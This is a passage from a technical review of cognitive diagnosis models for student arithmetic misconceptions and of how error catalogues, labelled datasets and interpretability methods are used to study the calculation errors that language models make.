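A student who cannot borrow may leave a problem blank, guess, or follow a malrule, and DINA treats all three alike. In 2009 Jimmy de la Torre extended DINA to multiple-choice questions by giving each answer option its own row in the Q-matrix. Elbulok reproduces de la Torre's coding for the problem 2 4/12 − 7/12. The middle column of the table below gives one way a student could reach each option.

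| Option | Possible working | Skills de la Torre assigned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 3/12 | 7 − 4 = 3 in place of 4 − 7 | Subtract |
| 2 1/4 | The same, then simplify 3/12 | Subtract, simplify |
| 1 9/12 | 1 16/12 − 7/12 | Borrow, subtract |
| 1 3/4 (correct) | The same, then simplify 9/12 | Borrow, subtract, simplify |

A DINA problem divides students into two groups, those with all the necessary skills and those without. A problem in the multiple-choice model can divide them into as many as five, one for each of four options and one for students whose skills match none of the options. In de la Torre's simulations, the multiple-choice model classified students more accurately than DINA, but it has many more parameters to estimate. For twenty questions with four options each, three of which are coded, it requires 240 item parameters, compared with 40 for DINA.

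De la Torre's coding still describes students by the skills they lack. It treats choosing 2 3/12 as a sign that the student cannot borrow, but the smaller-from-larger error produces the same answer when applied to the numerators.

*Combining Item Response Theory and Diagnostic Classification Models* (Bradshaw and Templin, 2013) presents a model that diagnoses misconceptions instead of skills. The model gives each student one score for overall ability and a separate probability of having each misconception. The odds of picking a particular wrong option over the correct one fall as ability rises, and also depend on whether the student has the misconceptions that the option reflects. The model fitted the answers of 10,039 American high school students to the Force Concept Inventory, a physics test, better than a model with ability alone. The better fit shows that wrong answers cluster in ways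 that ability does not explain, but it does not show that any one student's diagnosis is right.

Skills and misconceptions can also coexist. A student may know how to borrow and still take the smaller digit from the larger when hurried. Kuo, Chen and de la Torre (2018), in *A Cognitive Diagnosis Model for Identifying Coexisting Skills and Misconceptions*, give each problem four probabilities of a correct answer:

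| | No relevant misconception | At least one relevant misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Has every skill required | h | γ |
| Lacks a skill required | g | ε |

Kuo and colleagues tried the model on a fraction multiplication test from a Taiwanese elementary school. The model matched human raters' judgments of students' skills more closely than DINA did, and their judgments of students' misconceptions more closely than a model of misconceptions alone did. But it uses only right-or-wrong scores, so it could not separate the two subtraction malrules, which give wrong answers on the same problems.

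Elbulok combined several of these ideas by coding each answer option for both skills and misconceptions and ruling out impossible combinations. For example, if a misconception arises only in students who lack a certain skill, no student can have both. In one example with three skills and four misconceptions, such restrictions reduce the possible combinations from 128 to 45. In simulations with up to 5,000 students and 60 questions, the method beat simpler models only for skills and misconceptions that many options required. Elbulok recommends that at least 15 to 20 percent of options require each one. A test of ordinary length cannot come close to that for a catalogue of 103 subtraction bugs, most of them rare.

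### Which sets of problems fix the diagnosis

The three fraction problems cannot distinguish a student who lacks only common denominators from one who also cannot borrow. If a student cannot subtract numerators, the problems give no information about the other two skills. Testing more students won't help, because the skill combinations that the problems fail to distinguish predict exactly the same answers. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) formally treats groups of such combinations as equivalence classes, and identifies skills that appear only together with other skills as a source of this problem.

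Yuqi Gu and Gongjun Xu worked out exactly when a DINA test avoids this problem. In *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017), they prove that a test can recover its slip and guessing parameters, and the share of students with each combination of skills, if and only if it meets three conditions:

- For every skill, some problem requires that skill and no other. A Q-matrix with this property is called complete.
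- At least three problems require each skill.
- After setting aside one single-skill problem for each skill, no two skills have identical columns in what remains of the Q-matrix.

Three further problems would make the fraction test meet these conditions. Writing 3/4 in eighths requires only finding a common denominator, 20 − 9 requires only borrowing, and 21/25 − 8/25 requires borrowing and subtracting numerators but no common denominator. The test would then have six problems, the fewest possible for three skills. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) gives the minimum for K skills as K + ⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. With three skills this is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and with eight it is 12. Under the same conditions, researchers can in principle recover the Q-matrix itself from the data. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for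 the Identifiability of DINA Models* (2023) extends these conditions, unchanged, to problems with more than two response categories.

These theorems concern what unlimited data from many students would reveal. A single student who answers six problems and slips on one may still get the wrong diagnosis.

The conditions also explain why right-or-wrong scoring can't distinguish the two subtraction malrules, borrowing without reducing and smaller-from-larger. Suppose each column of the Q-matrix stands for a malrule, and a 1 marks a problem that a student using that malrule would get wrong. The two malrules then have the same column on every possible test, because they produce wrong answers on exactly the same problems.

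### Writing wrong options

The designer of a multiple-choice test decides which errors a student's answers can reveal. For arithmetic malrules, the designer generates the options mechanically by running each malrule on the question's numbers, and changes the numbers if two malrules give the same answer.

A student's answer to a single question may not reveal which misconception the student has. In *Towards a Bayesian Student Model for Detecting Decimal Misconceptions*, Goguadze, Sosnovsky and colleagues (2011) describe a test in which one type of problem is "Which is the greatest number?" with the options 0.237, 0.56 and 0.9. A student who thinks longer decimals are larger picks 0.237, but so does one who ignores the decimal point and compares 237, 56 and 9. A student who thinks shorter decimals are larger picks 0.9, which is correct. Comparing 0.01 with 0.3 separates the first two students,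 because only the one who goes by length chooses 0.01. Goguadze and colleagues allow for this overlap by linking a problem to several misconceptions and treating the links as probabilities. They also keep a separate category for wrong answers with no known cause.

Chiu, Köhn and Wang (2025), in *Plausible and Proper Multiple-Choice Items for Diagnostic Classification*, identify two ways coded options can fail. An option is redundant if the model expects nobody to choose it. In their example, students need two skills to calculate a sample variance, and one wrong option requires those two skills plus a third. Any student who has all three can find the correct answer, so the model predicts they will choose it. Options can also be ambiguous. Suppose the correct answer requires skills A, B and C, one wrong option requires only A, and another requires only B. A student with A and B but not C could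 choose either wrong option, and would be diagnosed differently depending on which they chose. De la Torre's original model avoided this by restricting how the skills for different options could overlap, which made questions harder to write.

When no program can generate the errors, designers take them from students' written answers. Shin, Guo and Gierl (2019), in *Multiple-Choice Item Distractor Development Using Topic Modeling Approaches*, used a statistical method that groups texts by their vocabulary to find 22 plausible misconceptions in 1,515 answers to a biology question. Students choose wrong options based on real answers for a reason. Earlier work described in *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* (2025) found that even students who scored below chance strongly favoured particular wrong options, which they would not do if they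 were guessing.

### Checking a diagnosis

*A Dual-Purpose Model for Binary Data* (Ma, Sorrel and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy and reliability for a 20-question test of ideas about heat, taken by 614 Chinese eleventh-graders. Experts had identified four misconceptions that the questions could reveal. The model estimates each student's ability and misconceptions from right-or-wrong answers. To measure its accuracy, Ma and colleagues used the fitted model to simulate a million students and their answers, then counted how often the model recovered the simulated students' misconceptions from those answers.

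| Misconception | Estimated share of students | Accuracy of always answering "absent" | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in contact need not move toward the same temperature | 34.6% | 65% | 78% |
| Temperature is a property of a material | 23.0% | 77% | 99% |
| Feeling hot or cold is unrelated to energy transfer | 22.7% | 77% | 92% |
| Materials can attract or hold heat and cold | 12.0% | 88% | 91% |

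Estimated ability correlated with true ability at 0.82. Ma and colleagues conclude that the classifications are reasonably reliable, especially for the last three misconceptions. In the third column, which is derived from the estimated shares, the classification for the last of these looks much less reliable. Only three questions involve that misconception, and it barely affected students' chances of success on one of them. Ma and colleagues think this may reflect a mistake in the Q-matrix. Because the simulation also assumes that the model is correct, it can show how consistently the test would classify students who behaved as the model describes, but not whether real students hold these beliefs.

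Interviews provide evidence from outside the model. For *Probabilistic Misconceptions*, Rubel (2002) had 173 students justify their answers to ten probability questions and interviewed 33 of them. Rubel analysed the reasons behind correct answers as well as wrong ones. Correct answers need this scrutiny because a student can choose them for a bad reason. In *Development of Diagnostic Assessments in Probability for Middle Graders*, Lee, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) revised their questions after expert reviews and interviews. They also expanded their list of conceptions and misconceptions because of what students told them.

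A diagnosis should also predict what the student will do next. Goguadze and colleagues tested this with 255 middle school students in Pittsburgh, who took three matched decimal tests of 42 problems each. The researchers trained their network on the first-test answers of 70 percent of the students. For each of the remaining 77, they updated it with the student's answers to the first two tests and predicted the answers to the third, taken a week after the second. The network predicted the exact answer 60 percent of the time and whether it would be correct 69 percent of the time. Its accuracy in predicting whether a student would show a given misconception was as high as 87 percent.

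Predicting the exact answer is the hardest of the three tasks and the most informative, because it requires distinguishing among wrong answers. Goguadze and colleagues compare their results with random prediction. A stricter baseline would predict the most common answer to each problem for every student, which would show how much individual diagnosis adds. Some students may also have changed their minds, since they studied worked examples containing errors between the first two tests. VanLehn had found that bugs can change overnight even without teaching.

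Teachers care whether a diagnosis helps them teach. In *A Psychometrically Sound Cognitive Diagnostic Model*, Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka (1992) used the effect of remedial teaching to validate rule-space diagnoses and concluded that the method diagnoses students' states of knowledge effectively.

### Applying the same habits to language models

A researcher diagnosing which malrule a language model follows has the same task as a teacher, but can set as many problems as they like. Rival malrules must still give different answers to those problems, or a probe will learn from examples that fit two malrules equally well. The dataset can also confound malrules with topics. If one malrule appears only in subtraction problems and another only in fraction problems, a feature that distinguishes subtraction from fractions will predict both labels perfectly.

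Models also make slips, though not quite in the way students do. When a model's output is partly random, it may answer a question with 124 on one attempt and 24 on the next. Without that randomness, it will normally give the same answer each time, so asking the same question a hundred times provides little more evidence than asking once. Researchers can get new evidence by changing the numbers in the question and counting how often the model gives the malrule's answer, the correct answer, or another wrong answer.

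The diagnosis then has to predict answers to problems that the researcher did not use to make it. The easiest test uses new numbers in the same template, and a harder one uses a word problem that calls for the same subtraction. Researchers should test a feature on both. Suppose a researcher picks a feature because it is active on the wrong answer 124 for 408 − 384 and on similar errors in column subtraction. If it is inactive when the same malrule appears in a story about a shop's stock, "borrowing error feature" is too broad a name for it.

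## Turning error catalogues into labelled data for language models

To test whether a feature represents borrowing without reducing, a researcher needs many texts that contain this error and many that contain a different error or none. Some researchers write programs that generate the errors. Others ask people to label students' answers or the wrong options that test writers invent.

### Malrules as programs

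Chen and colleagues based the 101 malrule programs in MalruleLib on 67 sources in education research and wrote 498 templates for them, about five per malrule. Nearly two thirds of the templates are in plain mathematical notation, and the rest put the problem in a setting such as money or distance. The library can produce over a million problems by changing the numbers in the templates.

The templates let a researcher look for the same malrule in problems that have little else in common. One malrule takes the square root of each term in a sum separately:

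| Template | Malrule's working | Malrule's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate f(x) = √(x² + 25) when x = 8 | √x² + √25 = x + 5 | 13 | √89 ≈ 9.43 |
| You walk 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. How far are you from the start in a straight line? | √8² + √3² = 8 + 3 | 11 | √73 ≈ 8.54 |

A student who adds the two distances walked, without thinking of a square root, also answers 11 to the second problem, so only the working distinguishes this student from one who has the malrule.

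Chen and colleagues write that the library's rules for choosing numbers guarantee that the malrule is triggered, but two of the twenty further examples in their appendix show otherwise. In one, a student who splits |x − 2| into |x| − |2| evaluates it at x = 10 and gets 8, which is correct. In the other, a student uses the volume formula to find the surface area of a container measuring 4 by 8 by 8 feet, but the volume in cubic feet and the surface area in square feet are both 256. The library presents both answers as errors. A researcher can remove such problems automatically by comparing the malrule's answer with the correct one.

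Some of the library's categories seem to overlap. Chen and colleagues report separate scores for "smaller_from_larger" and "subtract_smaller_from_larger_each_column", which sound like the same malrule. Another entry covers distributing over any operation that doesn't allow it, including square roots, so it includes the malrule in the table above. If a researcher used one of two identical entries for the positive cases and the other for the negatives, even a perfect feature would score an AUROC of 0.5.

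### Predicting a student's next error

Chen and colleagues used the library to test nine open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. The main task was to predict a student's next answer from one wrong answer.

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7% |
| Predict the next answer, same template | 56.1% |
| Predict the next answer, different template | 40.5% |
| Predict the next answer, different template, with the student's working | 46.5% |
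| Apply a malrule described in words | 32.3% |

All nine models did worse when the template changed, so part of their success on a single template probably came from copying a pattern in the numbers. Including the student's working helped eight of the nine. On average, one worked example of a mistake helped more than a description of the malrule.

The gap between 66 and 40 percent roughly measures how much harder it is to predict errors than to solve problems. The two tasks used different problems, because the cross-template test excluded the 24 malrules that have only one template. Borrowing without reducing appears to be one of these 24, judging by its number of test items. Some items may also have no single right answer, since two malrules can fit the one answer shown, as with 45 for 561 − 526. Chen and colleagues suggest that scores are also low because training pushes models to correct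 misconceptions instead of simulating them.

Scores for individual malrules are more useful than the average for research on features. Across all models and versions of the prediction task, accuracy was 83 percent for the square-root malrule, 30 percent for smaller-from-larger and 5 percent for borrowing from the bottom number. A model that reliably predicts the square-root error on new problems must have some information about that error in its hidden states, at least while it imitates a student. We have much less reason to expect a feature for an error that models almost never reproduce.

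### Where an error enters a solution

In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a narrower library, MalAlgoLib, to train models to hold misconceptions. It covers 16 types of linear equation with one unknown. The types form a graph in which each arrow is one correct step from an equation to a simpler one. A misconception is an alternative arrow, so the student takes one wrong step and then carries on from there. The paper reports 20 misconceptions, although its table lists 19. Most come from the algebra malrules that Payne and Squibb catalogued.

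On 3(2x + 3) = 27, three of these misconceptions work as follows:

| Procedure | Remove the brackets | Subtract the number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6x + 9 = 27 | 6x = 18 | x = 3 |
| Multiply only the number by 3 | 2x + 9 = 27 | 2x = 18 | x = 9 |
| Multiply only the x term by 3 | 6x + 3 = 27 | 6x = 24 | x = 4 |
| Add 6 and 18 instead of dividing | 6x + 9 = 27 | 6x = 18 | x = 24 |

In the second row, every step after 2x + 9 = 27 is correct algebra. The library therefore gives both the type of error and the step where it enters, so a researcher can check whether a feature becomes active at that step. A feature that is active only at x = 9 may be responding to a wrong final answer.

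Real assessments seldom allow this check, because they usually record only final answers, as Liu and colleagues point out.

### Labels on answer options

Question writers at Eedi, a British mathematics platform, design each wrong option to reveal a particular misconception. According to Eedi's *From Wrong Answers to Real Insights*, the company had no labels linking the options to the misconceptions, and tagging them by hand was slow and inconsistent. In a 2024 competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, Eedi asked entrants to build models that could match wrong options to misconceptions.

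Kavuri and colleagues count 1,869 questions and 4,370 labelled wrong options in the public dataset. The options are labelled with 1,604 different misconceptions, an average of fewer than three options per misconception. Only 23 misconceptions have at least 15 options, so the study's probes covered only those. The remaining 1,581 are too rare for most tests of a feature.

Eedi's labels describe the misconceptions that question writers expected. Students did not write the options, and the public data don't show how many students chose each one. Students can also choose the same option for different reasons. *Novice Learner and Expert Tutor* (Liu, Sonkar and colleagues, 2023), which used an earlier set of 482 Eedi options, assumes for simplicity that one misconception determines each wrong answer. In a counterexample from *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026), a student may answer −4 to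 (−2)² either by squaring the 2 and then putting the minus sign in front, or by multiplying −2 by 2.

Such overlaps can be common when the numbers are small. For one type of equation with fractions, Xu and Yu found that two malrules gave the same wrong answer for 12 of 54 combinations of small whole numbers. They also prove that if a language model sees only the problem and the answer, no amount of reasoning can add information about which malrule the student used.

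*MalAlgoQA* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2024) contains 807 mathematics questions with a written rationale for every option. In one, students must say how many times larger a square's area becomes when its 3-inch sides are each lengthened by 3 inches. The correct answer is 4, and the rationale for the wrong option 9 is that the student squared the change in length. Given an option and all four rationales, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, picked the right rationale for 96 percent of correct answers but only 66 percent of wrong ones.

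Each rationale in MalAlgoQA explains one answer to one question. Ross and Andreas (2025) object in *Learning to Make Mistakes* that these rationales are too specific to describe an error that recurs across problems. Someone would have to group them into error types before using them as labels for a feature.

Ross and Andreas's method, MISTAKE, generates labelled errors without any examples from people. A model might propose 17 as a wrong answer for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 (the correct answer is 27). A model then infers a misconception that would explain this answer, such as believing that the range is the largest number. Next, a model answers the question as a student with that misconception would. If it answers 17 again, the example gets more weight in training. A vague misconception, such as "doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest", often fails this check because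 it fits many wrong answers.

The check made the errors more realistic. With a model of 8 billion parameters, 23 percent of the unfiltered proposals matched one of the experts' wrong options in Eedi, compared with 37 percent of the answers that passed. With GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, the figure rose only from 45 to 49 percent. An answer that matches no expert option may still be one that students give. Passing the check shows only that the description is specific enough for a model to recover the answer. This is weaker evidence than running a malrule as a program, because the model that infers the misconception and the one that simulates the student start from the same base model and may make the same mistake about what the description implies.

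### Labels on students' own words

*Detecting Math Misconceptions* (Rittle-Johnson, Adler and colleagues, 2025) provides data closer to real student work, consisting of explanations that Eedi users wrote for their answers to 15 questions. Three experts prepared a rubric for each question, listing two to four likely errors, and trained raters gave each explanation a single code. On 2/3 × 5, for example, 23 percent of explanations showed the student turning 5 into 5/5. Across all questions, 27 percent showed a potential misconception.

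The dataset has 52,463 explanations, but 27 percent of them are paraphrases that a language model made from real ones. The model tended to correct spelling and capitalisation, so the researchers added a spelling mistake to half of the paraphrases and put half entirely in lower case. If a paraphrase and its original are split between the training and test sets, a probe can score well by recognising the text, so each pair should be kept in the same set.

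Most of the error codes apply to only one question, so researchers need to compare errors within the same question to avoid confounding error type with topic.

Two raters coded 24 percent of the explanations. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree and c is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. After the researchers dropped a question with weak agreement, the values ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

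People agree less when the categories are more general. For *ConceptKT* (2026), three experts read students' solutions and chose, from a list of 55 concepts, those that each problem required and those that the student lacked. Their agreement was 0.68 for the required concepts and 0.63 for the missing ones, measured with a version of κ for more than two raters.

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) studied labels for tutoring conversations. Two researchers sorted 100 student errors into five categories: uncertainty, using information from another problem, choosing the wrong operation, a conceptual gap, and a procedural slip. They could also withhold a diagnosis when the transcript had too little evidence. They disagreed on 29 cases (κ = 0.59) and settled these by discussion. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 then labelled the same cases.

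| Comparison | κ |
|---|---|
| The two people, before discussion | 0.59 |
| Each model with the people's final labels | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| Majority vote of the three models with the people's final labels | 0.57 |
| Each model with another model | 0.76 to 0.78 |

The models agreed with one another far more than with people because they shared a bias toward "conceptual gap", which was their most common wrong choice whatever the correct category was. They chose it for 61 percent of the procedural slips, though the sample had only six. They withheld a diagnosis in 9 to 10 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for people. In one case, the recording cut off before the student reached an answer, but all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap. A newer Gemini model at maximum reasoning effort agreed with people no better, at 0.59.

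The human labels are uncertain too, since the models matched them about as well as the two human labellers initially matched each other. Cohn and colleagues also deliberately picked many difficult cases, so agreement might be higher on ordinary ones. Even so, a researcher who checked one model's labels against another's would have found a κ near 0.77 and no sign of the bias.

### What wrong labels do to a test of features

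Random mistakes in the labels make a good feature look worse than it is. Suppose a researcher compares two errors and a proportion e of the labels in each group should be in the other. If a feature's true AUROC is A, the measured value will be, on average,

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5).

If 20 percent of the labels in the data are wrong, a perfect feature scores 0.80, and no feature can be expected to do better. A researcher might therefore reject a correct description of the feature or waste time searching for a better one.

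A shared bias is worse because it can favour the wrong feature. Suppose there are 100 conceptual gaps and 100 procedural slips, and a language model labels every gap correctly but also calls 61 of the slips conceptual gaps. A feature that perfectly separates the real gaps from the slips has an AUROC of 0.81 against these labels. A feature that responds to whatever misled the labelling model, and so is active on the 61 mislabelled slips as well as the gaps, scores 1.0. This could easily happen if the researcher looks for features in the same model that supplied the labels, or in a similar one. More data would not help, because the new labels would have the same bias.

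Programs avoid this bias because they start with the error and generate the text from it, but the text is tidy. In MalruleLib's subtraction examples, the malrule solutions go through the columns in the same order and notation, whereas the student whose recording cut off had said "6 divided by 8—so we carry the 2", which no template would produce. A feature could respond to the tidy layout rather than to the error, so researchers have to test for this by changing the wording.

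Student work contains the hesitations, missing steps and misspellings that a feature would have to handle in practice, but its labels are less certain than those of generated errors. If a feature performs well on generated errors and badly on student work, either the feature or the student labels could be wrong. The researcher can check by reading cases where the feature doesn't match the label, preferably ones where the student showed some working.

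## Whether language models make the errors that students make

Researchers can test whether a feature helps produce an error only in a model that makes that error. The catalogues describe students' errors, and models may make different ones.

### Which wrong options models prefer

In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) compared models with students on 3,202 four-option questions in six subjects. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5 percent of them chose correctly. The models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

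The researchers measured a model's preference for each option in two ways. They gave the model the question with all four options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They also gave it the question alone and recorded the probability it assigned to each option's text, averaged over the text's tokens. They compared these preferences with the share of students who chose each wrong option.

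| Measure | Correlation with students' choices (models of 7 billion parameters or more) | How often a model's wrong choice was the students' favourite (all sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of the option | 0.28 to 0.37 | 49 to 59% |
| Text of the option | 0.13 to 0.18 | 39 to 44% |

Picking at random among three wrong options would match the students' most common wrong answer 33 percent of the time, so the models resemble students somewhat, but only slightly on the second measure. Liu and colleagues think the letters work better because students also compare the options side by side. The letters might also work better because models favour certain positions in the list, and Liu and colleagues do not describe reordering the options. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) accounts separately for position preference and for a tendency to fall back on default choices when a question is hard, because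 both would otherwise distort estimates of what attracts a model to an option.

Model size made little difference. The smallest Qwen model got 1,781 questions wrong and chose the students' favourite wrong answer on 52 percent of them, while the largest got 435 wrong and chose it on 59 percent. Liu and colleagues also score each wrong choice by its popularity relative to the favourite, but even random choices can score high. In their example, 30, 20 and 15 percent of students choose the three wrong options, so picking the second scores 20/30, or 0.67, and picking among the three at random would average 0.72. The models averaged 0.73 to 0.80 with letters, but the study gives no random baseline for its own questions.

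Only 807 of the questions are in mathematics, and the study does not report them separately. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested only mathematics, using 631 questions from a US national assessment. They had ten open models play students at four levels of proficiency and pooled the answers into simulated classes. The share of simulated students who answered correctly correlated well with the real share (up to 0.82 when they combined three models). However, the simulated students' most common wrong answer matched that of real students on only 31 to 47 percent of questions.

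Guessing at random among the wrong options would pick the most popular one 33 percent of the time on questions with four options and 25 percent on those with five. Acquaye and colleagues put chance at 25 and 20 percent because they also count the correct option, so their weakest results may be no better than guessing. Matches were rarest in algebra, where researchers have catalogued malrules in detail. Models that were better at mathematics tended to be worse at simulating classes. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) similarly finds that larger models converge on estimates of difficulty that differ from students' experience, and attributes this to models' inability to suppress their knowledge.

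The evidence is also weak in other subjects. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 models on reading, history and economics questions. They rotated the options and adjusted the models' confidence to fit the human data as closely as possible. Even so, only a few very large models did significantly better than a baseline that treated all wrong options as equally attractive, and only on one set of reading questions. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.315 between models' and people's choices of wrong options on 502 reading questions. The correlation was only 0.086 for how well each wrong option separates weaker from stronger students.

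In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), language models predicted students' most common wrong answer with moderate success, possibly because their training data included educational texts about misconceptions. Most did no better than chance at predicting the least common wrong answer. Even accurate predictions would not show that models tend to make the same mistakes as students.

A model and a student can choose the same wrong option for unrelated reasons. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compares three models with 267 first-year physics students. GPT-5.2 consistently failed one question because of the word "comoving" in the English translation, so the researchers replaced it with "attached" and ran the question again. If they had looked only at the chosen option, they might have recorded the error as a misconception about physics.

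### How models calculate

Arithmetic allows a closer comparison because researchers can examine how a model arrives at each digit. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models on short problems such as 226 − 68, in which each number is a single token. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem to see which components affected the answer. A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers compute the result.

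Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, are enough to get most answers right. Most of them follow simple rules. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to results with a certain remainder, such as 4 when divided by 5, or to patterns of digits. Each raises the probability of the answers that fit its rule, and together they make 158 the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

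A student who borrows without reducing the next column gets 268 for 226 − 68. If a model that subtracts as this account describes also wrote 268, the malrule would describe its answer correctly, but the model would have no borrowing step for a feature to represent.

Models may work more like students than this suggests. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents preliminary evidence that some of these neurons belong to circuits that each handle one digit position. For example, a neuron that is active for results from 900 to 999 in effect detects a 9 in the hundreds place. A model with a separate circuit for each digit could get one digit wrong and the rest right, as students often do.

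### Wrong carries

A model normally writes the leftmost digit of a sum first, so it has to work out the carry into that column before writing any digit to the right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B gets this wrong on 10,000 problems that each add three ten-digit numbers. Most wrong digits were off by one, as they would be if the model had the wrong carry.

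Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the "carry potential", and rounds it down to get the carry. For a given column, the potential is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the original digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11. The potential at the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

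The model's estimate is noisy, so the carry it uses is ⌊Φ + ε⌋, where ε is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the brackets mean rounding down. The carry is wrong when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. Wen and colleagues found that σ ≈ 0.05 fitted the model's errors best. At that level, an error at 1.51 is almost impossible. In 153 + 392 + 153, however, the potential is 1.9 + 0.08 = 1.98, and the noise would push it past 2 about a third of the time. The model would then write 7 in the hundreds place, giving 798 instead of 698 if the other digits are right.

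The measured error rate did peak near whole numbers and was lowest halfway between them. The fitted noise rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and to 0.25 with five.

An off-by-one digit could also come from adding the column incorrectly. To test this, Wen and colleagues used probes to read the column sum and the carry from the hidden states, then recalculated the digits from them. Of the recalculated digits, 86.7 percent were correct. Replacing the decoded carry with the true carry raised this to 96.0 percent, while replacing the decoded column sum with the true sum raised it only to 90.5 percent. The carry was therefore the main source of error, although a minority of errors seemed to come from the column sum.

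Wen and colleagues also steered the model from one carry toward the next. This changed the output digit from 4 to 5 or from 5 to 4, and states near a threshold needed a smaller change. They intervened in the final layer, where the same direction also separates the outputs 4 and 5, so the result is weak evidence about how the model computed the carry.

### Taxonomies built from models' own errors

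The strongest models of late 2026 prove open theorems and seldom get school arithmetic wrong. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-rithmetic* that mathematicians were already using AI to solve open problems by the start of the year. But they also found that the leading models of 2025 got more sums wrong as the numbers got longer, and occasionally failed on short ones. They gave each model 100 addition problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better.

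Bie and colleagues sorted the wrong answers with rules that a program can apply, much as Brown and Burton had done for children.

| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The first six digits or more match the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places | 555555 + 123456 gives an answer starting 567900, as 5555550 + 123456 does |
| Close carry | The first wrong digit is one too large and the next column adds up to 9, or one too small and the next column adds up to 10 | 10 + 19 = 39 |
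| Runaway | The answer is at least 50 percent longer than the correct one | 1234 becomes 123412 |

Misalignments and close carries account for 88 percent of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63 percent by GPT-5 and 92 percent by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Close carries also fit the explanation by Wen and colleagues, since a column that sums to 9 or 10 puts the potential near a whole number. Misalignments seem to depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens, a cause that no catalogue of children's errors would include. GPT-5 splits digits into groups of three, and it was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three.

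*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) uses a rougher taxonomy for four-digit multiplication. The researchers inspected the mistakes of two small models and defined four categories. One switches a column sum between 9 and 10, and the others add a small random number to the answer or replace a random digit. The researchers chose the mix of categories that gave one model the best final accuracy, so the proportions do not show how common each error is. Both taxonomies cover only calculation, not the errors a model makes in a proof.

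### The same answer from a different process

The student malrule most similar to a close carry is the addition bug in which the student never clears the carry. The two errors can produce the same answer, but changing the numbers in the problem distinguishes them.

| Problem | Correct answer | Student who never clears the carry | Model that makes an error wherever a carry is close |
|---|---|---|---|
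| 328 + 967 | 1295 | 1395 | 1395 |
| 328 + 917 | 1245 | 1345 | 1245 |
| 324 + 974 | 1298 | 1298 | 1398 |

In the first problem, the student carries 1 from the ones column and uses it twice. The model's potential at the hundreds column is 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95, close enough to 1 for the model to add a carry that does not exist. In the second problem, the student makes the same error, but the model does not because its potential is only 0.45. In the third, the ones column produces no carry for the student to reuse, but the model's potential is 0.98, so only the model makes an error.

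The model in the table makes the error every time, but real models do not. Bie and colleagues found that errors on close carries are largely independent, each with about the same probability p. A sum with n close carries then has no such errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 2 percent, a sum with 20 close carries would be free of them about two thirds of the time.

A close carry therefore meets only part of Brown and VanLehn's standard for a bug. A researcher can predict the wrong digit and where it can occur, but only the probability that it will occur. In that respect a close carry is more like a slip than a malrule, although students' slips are not usually so predictable. A researcher looking for a feature that causes the error should expect to find something like uncertainty about a carry, and might find nothing that resembles a stored wrong procedure.

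### Natural errors

Researchers can study errors that a model makes unprompted, errors that it makes on request, and errors that they train it to make. Only unprompted errors are direct evidence of what goes wrong in ordinary use. If ablating a feature prevents these errors, the feature helped to cause them.

Errors in the catalogued forms are hard to collect from language models. Large models make too few errors on school problems, so researchers have to use small models, some of which are now also too accurate. On the questions used by Acquaye and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B was right 56 percent of the time, but Qwen3-4B, a model of similar size, was right 93 percent of the time. Qwen3-4B did fail on the long sums used by Wen and colleagues. Longer numbers produce more errors, but those errors are likely to be close carries and misalignments. Researchers also have to diagnose each wrong answer,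 with the same ambiguities that arise with students.

### Prompted errors

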